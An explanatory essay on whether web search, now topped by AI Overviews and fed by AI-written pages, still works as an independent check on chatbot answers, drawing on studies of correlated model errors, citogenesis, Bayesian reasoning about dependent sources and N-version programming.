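# Checking AI answers by web search when the web and its summaries are written by AI

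## How people check an AI answer by searching

Lay verification is a non-expert's attempt to find out whether a claim is true. Today it mostly means searching the web, often to check a claim made by an AI chatbot. Since 2024, Google and other search engines have often shown an AI summary above the links. A language model writes this short text in reply to the query, and Google calls its version an AI Overview. Someone who searches the web to check a chatbot's answer may therefore read the output of a second language model before reaching any page written by a person.

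Suppose a person asks a chatbot how the Romans told time at night, and it replies in a confident, well-written paragraph that they used sundials. The answer is wrong, because sundials don't work in the dark and the Romans used water clocks instead. The person doubts the answer, types the question into Google, reads the AI Overview, perhaps opens a link, and decides whether to believe the chatbot.

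### The chatbot's answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece. The software picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. None of the steps involves looking up a fact. The answers are often true because the training text contains many true statements and because developers train the model further to give good answers. But a phrase can also be probable for reasons that have little to do with its truth. Far more pages are about Roman sundials than about Roman timekeeping after dark, so "sundial" is a likely continuation even when the question includes "at night".

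The grammar and tone are just as good when the answer is false, so the reader gets no warning from the prose. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) uses the common name "hallucination" for text that is fluent and plausible but inaccurate or unsupported. A strong model of late 2026 would probably get the Roman question right, but the same mechanism matters more on questions people have written less about.

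Many chatbots now search the web too, retrieving pages before or while they answer. This makes them less dependent on what the model learned in training. It also means that a person who checks the answer on Google may find the same pages the chatbot used.

### The list of links

A search engine keeps an index of web pages and ranks those that match a query. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* describes the main signals. The software interprets the query, correcting the spelling and allowing for synonyms, so a search for "change laptop brightness" also finds a manufacturer's page about how to "adjust" it. It then estimates relevance from whether the query's words occur in a page's headings and text and from how earlier searchers behaved. It estimates quality from indirect signs, such as whether other prominent websites link to the page, and from feedback from human evaluators.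 Ease of use counts when pages are otherwise about equal, and the searcher's location, settings and past searches also affect the results.

These signals describe a page, its publisher or the searcher. They don't measure whether a particular sentence is true, and a respected, well-linked site can publish a false one. For most of Google's history, readers saw a list of titles from different publishers and decided for themselves which to open and whom to trust.

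### The AI Overview

Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* defines the feature as "an AI-generated snapshot with key information and links to dig deeper". It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes its answer from retrieved documents. Google's guide for website owners describes the steps. The model turns the query into several related ones, a technique called query fan-out. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, the extra queries might cover the best herbicides and ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Google's ranking systems fetch pages from the index for these queries. The model then writes a reply from information in those pages, shown with links to pages that are supposed to support it.

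An AI overview appears as a few paragraphs or bullet points above the ordinary results. Google hides the rest of a long overview behind a "Show more" button. The overview links to sources both in the text and in a separate panel. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, counted an average of about seven pages in the panel and about six in the text, with most appearing in both. Someone who checked every source would have half a dozen pages to read for one overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that nearly 30% of the web domains cited in overviews did not appear in the first page of results for the same query, so an overview is more than a summary of those results.

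Google says AI Overviews generally do not make things up in the way other AI products might, because the model works from retrieved pages. According to its May 2024 post *AI Overviews*, the errors that remain usually come from misreading a query, misreading a nuance in a web page, or a lack of good information on the subject. A summary can therefore be false because the model repeated a false page or because it distorted a correct one. Opening the cited page can expose a distortion, but if the page itself is false, it will only confirm the false summary. Xu and colleagues put the share of claims unsupported by the cited pages at 11%, but this figure does not measure whether the pages were correct.

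### How it differs from a featured snippet

Google put answers above the links long before it had AI Overviews. Its featured snippets, introduced in January 2014, are boxes that normally quote one web page and link to it.

The Roman question comes from a Google post on how this older feature, the snippet, works. Google admitted that a search for "How did the Romans tell time at night" had until recently brought up a snippet about sundials. The software had matched the question to the more general one of how the Romans told time, because many more pages dealt with it. The page behind the snippet did mention water clocks, so anyone who opened it could have found the right answer. A person checking the chatbot's mistake at that time would have seen it confirmed at the top of Google by a snippet that no language model had written, so false agreement between an answer and a search page predates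 AI summaries.

Searchers used to read snippets of text from a published page, and they could ask who had published it. An AI Overview instead combines several pages in new wording. A sentence in it may not match any sentence on those pages exactly, and the reader has to work out which link goes with which claim. But an overview can answer a question that no single page answers well, and it can bring together sources the searcher would otherwise have to find one by one.

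In both formats, the wording of a query can tilt the answer. Google conceded in its post on snippets that searches for whether reptiles are good pets and whether they are bad pets returned contradictory snippets, because the software favoured pages that matched the slant of the question. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives a similar warning about its newer conversational search, with iguanas as the example. A person who checks a chatbot's answer by typing "did Romans use sundials at night" has put that answer into the query, so if the result agrees, the wording may be part of the reason.

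### From a US launch to billions of users

AI Overviews began as part of the Search Generative Experience, an experiment that Google opened to volunteers in May 2023. The trade publication Search Engine Land reported that Google then tested the summaries on some ordinary users in March 2024. Google launched them in the US on 14 May 2024. In the announcement, *Generative AI in Search*, Google's vice president for Search promised that the company's model could "take the legwork out of searching" (Reid, 2024). Within weeks, users had found overviews that gave absurd advice, and Google restricted the kinds of query that produce an overview.

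Google expanded AI Overviews beyond the United States in August 2024. Venkatachary (2024) announced that October, in *AI Overviews in Search are coming to more places around the world*, that the next expansion would take them past one billion users a month. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and found that the number of countries with AI Overviews had grown from 7 to 229. Google reported more than two billion users in July 2025. By May 2026, the company put the figure at over 2.5 billion a month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*.

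In AI Mode, which Google started testing in March 2025, the AI reply becomes the main content of the page, and the user can ask follow-up questions as in a chatbot. Google expanded it globally in October 2025. In May 2026, Google's *A new era for AI Search* reported that AI Mode had more than one billion monthly users. It also introduced a redesigned search box and a way to ask a follow-up question under an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode. Michigan Public (2026) described the change as a merger of AI and traditional web search. By July, Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience, according to *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026).

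At the end of 2026, AI Mode still accounts for a small part of searching. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reported that it made up 6.8% of searches in October, based on data from Similarweb, which measures web traffic. Prompts per session had more than doubled since January. AI Mode can have a billion monthly users and still have a share below 7% because anyone who uses it once in a month counts as a user. People still typically check an answer on a results page with links. Whether an AI Overview appears above the links depends heavily on the query. A full question, which is what someone checking a chatbot would naturally type, brings one up much more often than a few keywords do.

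### Reading, clicking and deciding

Many people who read an AI overview don't open any of the links. Aral and colleagues cite an analysis by the Pew Research Center, a US survey organisation, in which Google users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. The summaries may not have caused this difference, because they may appear for queries that need fewer clicks anyway. Xu and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a randomised field experiment, in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Users also rarely compare an overview with its sources, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of overviews on health questions.

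These figures describe searching in general, and none are limited to people checking an answer. Someone who already suspects an answer may click more than someone who wants a recipe or an opening time.

People report less trust in AI search summaries than their clicking suggests. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 US adults in August 2025 for *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. Among those who had seen such summaries, 53% had at least some trust in them, but only 6% had a lot, and 46% had little or none. Aral and colleagues describe a large experiment in which reference links made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were incorrect or invented. The effect was larger among people with less education and those who worked outside technology, who also find it hardest to check an answer.

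### Why developers depend on the same check

Companies that build language models need people to judge the models' answers. In a common form of training, a person picks the better of two answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. Companies also have people grade a system before they release it. Google tested AI Overviews before launch using its search quality rating programme, in which paid raters evaluate results. No rater is an expert in every subject a model can answer questions about, from medicine to tax law to Roman timekeeping, so raters check factual claims outside their own field mainly by searching the web.

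In search-based oversight, people, often non-experts, supervise a model by judging its answers with the help of web search. This depends on the search revealing the model's mistakes. If a rater looks up the sundial answer, finds the same error in an AI Overview and marks the answer correct, the developer receives a wrong label. Training on many such labels can make the model more likely to repeat that kind of error.

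The private user and the paid rater therefore face the same uncertainty about how much they learn when search agrees with the AI answer. An overview that matches the chatbot's answer may rest on several pages by historians who worked from different evidence. It may also rest on an article that somebody produced with a chatbot, or repeat an old mistake that both models learned from the same text. These cases can look identical on the screen, but the first is much stronger evidence that the answer is right.

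## Three views of what AI has done to checking by search

People who study search disagree about whether it is still a good way to check an AI answer, because they disagree about how often a chatbot's answer and the search results that seem to confirm it contain the same mistake. Some argue that search is no longer an independent check because language models now write much of what it returns. Others think ordinary people check better with AI search than they did with a list of links. A third group points out that copied errors were widespread on the web long before chatbots, and expects most of the harm to occur on questions that few good pages cover.

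Few writers defend any of these positions in full. Most supply one or two of the premises, and some would reject the conclusion others draw from their work.

### Search is no longer independent

A check is independent if it is no more likely to be wrong when the answer is wrong than when the answer is right. Two thermometers from different makers come close to this, unless they share a faulty part that makes both read wrong. Engineers use the term common-mode failure for apparently separate checks that fail together because they share a cause.

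The argument about search has the same form. The chatbot's answer, the pages a person finds when checking it and the summary above those pages increasingly come from a few language models. These models were trained on much the same text, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Search is therefore more likely than before to repeat a chatbot's error, and agreement between the two is weak evidence that the answer is right.

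Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They ran the pages these services cited through an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether a model wrote a text, and it flagged about 16% of those it could read. They also checked 200 of the flagged pages for a statement that the publisher had used AI, and found none. The 16% figure doesn't show how many pages contain errors, since a page that a model wrote from a hospital leaflet may be as accurate as the leaflet. Allaham and Diakopoulos grant that AI text is not necessarily poor, and they don't claim that search has stopped working as a check.

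The evidence on summaries comes from Aral and colleagues, who compared the text of AI answers with that of ordinary search results. The AI answers varied less in every subject category, even after the researchers had a model rewrite a sample of both in the same style. They also linked to more low-credibility sources. Readers can notice conflicts among ten differing results, but not when they see only a single smooth answer. Low variety isn't a problem when the answer is right, though. Aral and colleagues still recommend opening at least two primary sources behind any AI answer on health, money, law or civic matters, which implies that checking can still work.

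Two groups have simulated what could happen as AI pages multiply. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), who work for the South Korean search company Naver, collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 search questions with known answers. They had a small language model combine those pages into new articles designed to rank well, and added these one at a time until each question had twenty. By that point, AI had written two thirds of the available pages and about 80% of the ten that the search software ranked highest. When a model answered the questions from the top results, its accuracy stayed between 68% and 71% throughout.

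Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy". All twenty new articles were rewrites of material from the same ten pages, so a person who found all thirty in agreement would have only ten pages' worth of evidence. However, the simulation doesn't show that answers get worse. The rewritten articles were correct more often than the originals, 67% against 52%, so a person checking a fact against them might have done rather well.

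The other simulation comes from Graphite, a firm that advises companies on how to appear in AI answers. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had a model answer a question from real web pages, turned the answer into an article, added it to the pages and asked again. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time.

One question was about the best current streamers on Twitch, a live video site. At the start, ten answers based on the same pages named different people. After five rounds, all ten named the same people, including a streamer who had appeared in only half of the first answers but not another who had appeared often. When Druck and Smith ran the simulation on this question nine times, the final set of names was different each time. The final agreement depended partly on which answers had happened to become articles, even though it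 looked like a consensus.

Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* also found that the model cited articles written from its own answers most often, at a rate of 38.9%, against 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. This is the closest the evidence comes to the feared loop, in which a chatbot's answer becomes a web page that then confirms the answer. But Druck and Smith left out factual questions because they reasoned that the answers should agree anyway, so their results don't show a false fact spreading this way. They also added no new human-written pages as the rounds went on. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) adds that Graphite has a commercial stake in the subject and that a simulation can't prove real AI search is collapsing.

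The weak step in this argument is inferring that web pages and chatbot answers contain the same errors because AI wrote both. These studies show that AI pages reach search results and that AI answers can become uniform, but none of them measured how often a search repeats the mistake a chatbot has just made.

### Ordinary checkers are better off

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, thinks AI answers should be compared with what a person of similar ability would have come to understand by using ordinary search. In *Comparing the wrong things*, Caulfield (2025) argues that critics of AI search often compare them with a perfect answer instead. They ask an AI a question, catch a mistake and conclude that nobody should use it.

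Many people do badly with ordinary search. In *Look before you leap*, Caulfield describes a search for "vitamin K eczema" that returns a mix of blogs, research papers, Reddit posts and sites that sell skin cream. Each link suits somebody, but the searcher has to recognise what kind of page it is. A person who wants to know what medical associations think may land on a supplement shop, fail to notice and believe what it says. Caulfield regards this mainly as a problem of relevance, because the shop would suit someone who wanted to buy the cream. In *Google Search's AI is (or should be) about cognitive load*, Caulfield adds that people without training see a list in which nothing quite fits the question, and then have to combine the pages themselves.

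A chatbot with search can take over some of this work. It reads several pages and gives the person some context before the first click. The person can then ask for a table of statements from medical associations, or ask whether a journal has a good reputation, before choosing links. A chatbot can also reject a false premise, such as the one about Roman sundials at night, whereas a list of links may follow the wording of the question.

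Caulfield told NPR, in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, that he now prefers to start with chatbots or Google's AI Mode when looking for sources outside his expertise. He recalled a conspiracy theory whose only existing rebuttal was in Turkish, which the AI found and summarised for him. In its own test, NPR asked how many people had signed a petition in Taiwan, and ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to originate with Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. This answer is useful because it warns the reader that several reports may share one source, which a list of links would not show.

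On this view, an ordinary person ends up better informed with AI search, even though the AI is sometimes wrong and some of its sources overlap. For Caulfield, being informed means knowing what evidence exists and which way it points, which is broader than getting one fact right. His example is a popular claim about the knowledge of the Dogon, a people of Mali. He thinks believing the claim matters less than not knowing that researchers have studied it since the 1930s and that their work weighs against it.

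Google made a narrower case in a May 2024 post, after users mocked the first AI Overviews. It said that overviews show only information that top web results back up, and that its tests had found them about as accurate as featured snippets. This is weak support, because the post gives no accuracy figures and featured snippets can be wrong too. One stated that the Romans used sundials at night. Google also reports that fewer than one in seven million unique queries produced an overview that broke its content policies, but those policies concern harmful or obscene material, so an ordinary factual error wouldn't count.

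Caulfield's argument is better, but he says he doesn't know how the comparison would turn out. To find out, somebody would have to watch people use each method and then test what they had learned. He also discloses that he occasionally does paid consulting for Google.

Evidence about the tools is mixed. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that leading models did poorly at fact-checking even with web search, although they had to make finer distinctions than true or false. In NPR's test of state propaganda, run with the ratings company NewsGuard, chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, but AI summaries failed more often. So the case for AI looks stronger for chatbots that people choose to question than for summaries that appear automatically above the links.

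### Copied errors are an old problem

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, added an alternative name he had made up, "Brazilian aardvark", to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. About a year later he searched for the phrase and found hundreds of websites that used it. The name later appeared in the Independent, the Daily Mail and a book from the University of Chicago. Wikipedia's article eventually cited a 2010 piece in the Telegraph as evidence for the name, as Eric Randall reported in The New Yorker in 2014.

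Anyone who doubted Wikipedia's new name for the coati and searched for a second source would have found several respectable ones, all apparently derived from a teenager's joke. This is circular confirmation, in which a second source seems to confirm a claim but derives from the first, and here it happened without a language model. The webcomic xkcd named the Wikipedia version "citogenesis".

Scholars also cite sources without checking them. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, librarian Aaron Tay (2025) discusses a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations on Google Scholar, some in articles dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. He suspects that at least some of these were human errors, but warns that the citing journals are so poor that the dates may be wrong. People can produce such a reference by merging two similar papers in memory or by copying a faulty entry from another bibliography.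 Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of those who cite a paper have read it.

Search engines have always had to deal with people who write pages for the ranking software. Axios recalls the "keyword stuffing" of the 1990s and 2000s, when marketers crammed popular search terms into their pages or hid them there. Some showed Google's software one version of a page and human visitors another. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that traditional search was never perfectly useful or neutral. Daring Fireball's *Don't Throw the Baby Out With the Generative AI Bullshit Bathwater* (2024) compares today's arguments against asking AI questions with the 1990s argument that people shouldn't cite web pages because anyone could publish anything online.

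People who hold this view conclude from this history that AI has changed the speed and volume of copying but not its nature. They predict more damage on questions with few good pages, where one bad page can dominate, because a search on a well-covered question will usually turn up something that contradicts a copied error. Such a gap in coverage is called a data void, and Google used the idea to explain why an overview had advised people to eat rocks. Hardly anyone had written seriously about how many rocks to eat, so the overview relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Consistent with this prediction, Wack reported in a working paper that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

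This history shows that circular confirmation doesn't require AI, but AI could still make it much more common. Breves's joke spread because people copied it by hand, one article at a time, whereas a model can produce a hundred versions of a claim in an afternoon. Tay himself thinks AI speeds up the spread of nonexistent references, but he stresses that nobody has good data on how much. It is therefore unclear how much more circular confirmation searchers encounter now.

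### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how dependent the sources are on each other. Counting AI-written pages doesn't settle this. Even on a web full of them, a search could expose a chatbot's mistake if different models go wrong on different questions. Pages written by people could also confirm the mistake, if they and the chatbot both took it from Wikipedia. A useful measurement would take chatbot answers known to be wrong and count how often a search returns the same wrong answer. It would also need the same count for the older web, since human authors copied each other too.

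**How much AI text a checker meets** should be easier to establish, but even Graphite's own figures seem to conflict. It has found that AI-written articles largely don't appear in Google and ChatGPT, but in the sample for its collapse study, a detector flagged about four in ten of the pages that ChatGPT cited. The study counted partly AI-written pages as AI, and its sample leaned heavily towards questions that compare products, businesses and other named things, which attract marketing. Someone checking a date or a drug dose may meet a quite different mix.

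If the danger lies mainly in thinly covered questions, it may still affect much everyday checking. Coverage depends on how many pages address the particular claim, and by that measure thin coverage is probably common even on familiar subjects. The Romans and the coati are both well documented, but few pages dealt with Roman timekeeping after dark, and no independent page dealt with a nickname Breves had just invented.

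Caulfield's optimism depends on people being able to discount or trace sources. The person in his examples asks for better sources and questions the ones that come up. But many searchers read only the summary, so they can benefit only from the first reply. Tracing may also be getting harder, because a model can reword a false claim and leave no distinctive phrase to search for. Breves's edit was easy to identify because "Brazilian aardvark" was such an odd phrase, and a search found no use of it before July 2008.

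The remaining question is whether the older web did better, and the optimists and the pessimists could both be right. AI search might give people more correct answers overall while making the remaining errors harder to catch, because the chatbot and the search now share more of them. Someone looking up a skin cream would probably accept that tradeoff, but it is much worse for a company that pays people to find its model's mistakes.

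## What a second source is worth when it shares an origin with the first

A search result that matches a chatbot's answer supports it only to the extent that the result would have differed if the answer were wrong. The websites that called the coati a "Brazilian aardvark" took the name from Wikipedia, so they would have repeated it whether it was genuine or a joke. Finding a hundred of them gave a reader no more reason to believe Wikipedia.

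Most cases are less clear, because the reader can't tell whether a page derives from the answer it seems to confirm. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, can be used to calculate how much that uncertainty weakens the page as evidence.

### The calculation

The rule is simplest in odds. If a chatbot's answers are right with probability 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1, because it gives nine right answers for every wrong one. A check changes the odds like this:

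odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often the page would agree in the two possible situations:

likelihood ratio = P(page agrees, if the answer is right) ÷ P(page agrees, if the answer is wrong)

If the ratio is 1, the page would agree equally often either way, and the odds stay where they were.

Suppose an independent page is wrong one time in ten, whether or not the chatbot is right, and that when both are wrong, they contain the same mistake half the time. The page then confirms a right answer with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18, so confirmation raises the odds that the chatbot is right from 9:1 to 162:1, a probability of 99.4%.

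Now suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody copied the page from the chatbot's answer. A copy always agrees with the answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. The page confirms a right answer with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and a wrong one with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. The ratio of these probabilities drops to 1.8, and confidence reaches only 94.2%.

| Chance that the page is a copy | Agrees with a right answer | Agrees with a wrong answer | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after agreement |
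|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 99.4% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.145 | 6.3 | 98.3% |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.525 | 1.8 | 94.2% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% |

With these invented probabilities, even a 10% chance of copying cuts the ratio by about two thirds. The pattern is general. An independent page rarely repeats the chatbot's exact mistake, so even a small chance of copying can account for most of the false confirmations.

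A page that contradicts the chatbot can't be a copy of its answer, so the reader can treat it as independent. Confidence in the answer then falls from 90% to about 49%, however likely copying was. But contradictions are rarer when the page may be a copy. An independent page fails to confirm 95% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while a page with a 50% chance of being a copy fails to confirm only 47.5%.

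### Why several copies count as one

If three agreeing pages are independent of the chatbot and of each other, the reader can multiply the starting odds by all three ratios, 18 × 18 × 18, to get odds of more than 50,000 to 1. If two of the pages are copies of the third, they would agree with it whether it was right or wrong. Each copy therefore has a ratio of 1, and the three together have a ratio of 18, the same as a single page. If all three come from the chatbot's own answer, their combined ratio is 1 and the search adds no evidence.

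Sources can also overlap without being copies. Statisticians use a formula for the number of independent sources that a group of k partly dependent ones is worth:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The term r is the average correlation between the sources' errors. It is 0 when one source's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 when the sources always err together. When r is 1, the formula gives the equivalent of one source, however large k is.

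Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli counted a judgment as right if it matched the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. People disagree on many of the items, so some of the "errors" are debatable, but the gap is too large for that to be the main explanation.

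### Four routes to dependence

Two sources may agree because both reflect the truth, just as two thermometers in a 20-degree room can both show 20 degrees without one copying the other. The second source loses value as a check only when it shares errors with the first, which can happen in four ways.

**The same model** may have produced both texts. Someone who asks Google's Gemini chatbot a question and then reads an AI Overview is using two products from one family of models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. By the formula above, ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models were worth about 2.2.

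Asking the same chatbot again is a weak check for the same reason. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, often gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. Agreement was still a positive, though weak, sign of correctness in every comparison Ding made.

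Shared training data can give different companies' models the same false belief, since they all learn from much the same public web. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes. These figures probably overstate the effect of shared training data, because a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, even those who have read nothing in common.

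Two systems that have nothing else in common can make the same error if they retrieve the same page. If a chatbot with search and an AI Overview both retrieve the satirical article about eating rocks, both may repeat its advice. A reader who then opens the link will have seen the advice in three texts that share one origin. Switching to another company's chatbot would not help if it also retrieved the article.

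**Pages written from a model's output** are the copies in the worked example. Druck and Smith simulated this route and found that answers converged as articles based on those answers accumulated.

A reader who sees two matching sentences usually can't tell which of the four routes produced them. The calculation works without knowing this, because all four make the page more likely to agree with a wrong answer, but the right remedy depends on the route. Another company's model may avoid a mistake peculiar to one model, but if the error came from a false page, the reader needs a source that doesn't rely on that page.

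### Programs written separately fail together

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program to the same specification. A computer runs all the programs on the same input and uses the majority's output. If each program fails once in a thousand runs and the failures are independent, two given programs fail together only once in a million. By the mid-1980s, Airbus used two separately written programs in the A310's wing-flap controls.

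Knight and Leveson tested that assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two American universities to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could use any reference book but were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

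Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, about 127 inputs would have been expected to cause shared failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Common-mode failure was part of the explanation. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and the shared faults they had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points. If the points are in line, the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student allowed for only one of these cases. They seem to have made the same mistake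 because it is an easy one to make in this problem.

Supporters of N-version programming objected that the students had worked too casually. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA-led group had since tested 20 programs, written by a method close to the critics' preferred one, and had also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that failures were not independent in the one program they studied.

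In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the 1986 specification to AI coding tools running models from several companies, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial test. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faults were in two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle sometimes contains them. This mistake appeared in programs from different companies' tools and in different programming languages.

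### Language models share errors

Programs that fail on the same input may still produce different outputs, in which case a vote or a comparison would reveal the problem. A wrong chatbot answer is harder to catch when the second source gives the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to count how often two models picked the same wrong option when both were wrong.

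On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

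Random choice is a weak baseline, since a good exam question includes at least one tempting wrong option that people would pick too. This matters more to someone explaining why models agree than to someone relying on their agreement. Multiple choice may also exaggerate the overlap, because a model that writes a free answer has many more ways to be wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. A basic measure of similarity takes the agreement above this level and divides it by the most there could be:

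similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models match on 91% of questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this by distinguishing different wrong answers and by using the probability a model gives to each option. They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

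Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, the large version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of error when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Models less accurate than the judge got inflated scores because the judge marked shared mistakes as correct.

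The main challenge to these findings is that some questions are harder than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the kind of leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.) Once they allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the extra correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But their method infers difficulty from how many models fail, so a weakness the models share can look like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the correlation disappeared, and it returned as they added other companies' models. They conclude that the data can't show which explanation is right.

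Some questions are harder than others, and this weakens a check even if models have no special tendency to make the same mistakes. Suppose a chatbot and a web page are always right on the easy half of questions, and each is wrong 20% of the time, independently, on the hard half. Over all questions, the page is wrong 10% of the time. But if the chatbot is wrong, the question must be a hard one, so the page's chance of being wrong is 20%. Someone who could recognise a hard question would allow for this by trusting the chatbot less from the start, but a person with no background in the subject often can't tell which questions are hard.

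Two further studies used questions without answer options. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of the models failed the same 17 (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail only about 2%, so pairwise figures can understate how often a whole group fails. The models may have given different wrong answers, though, and a problem they all failed may have a faulty answer key. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) addresses both points in a test of 15 small models that estimated quantities. The models tended to miss on the same questions and in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7 on measures that limit the effect of extreme values. Removing questions with suspect answers made little difference.

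None of these experiments involved a web search, so they show only that a second model is a weaker check than one would expect from its separate origin.

### When a dependent source still helps

A source that shares some of the chatbot's errors can still be worth consulting if it makes few errors of its own. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that shows when this holds. Take a set of false claims, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of them that two checkers accept. If ρ is the correlation between the checkers' errors, then

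share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The p₁p₂ term is the overlap that independent checkers would have by chance, and the rest comes from correlation. The total overlap can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because any false claim that both checkers accept is also one that the better checker accepts.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 false claims, a chatbot accepts 100 and a reference site accepts 50. If their errors are independent, they both accept only 5, so the site repeats 5% of the chatbot's mistakes. If their errors overlap as much as possible, they both accept 50, so the site repeats half of the chatbot's mistakes but still exposes the other half.

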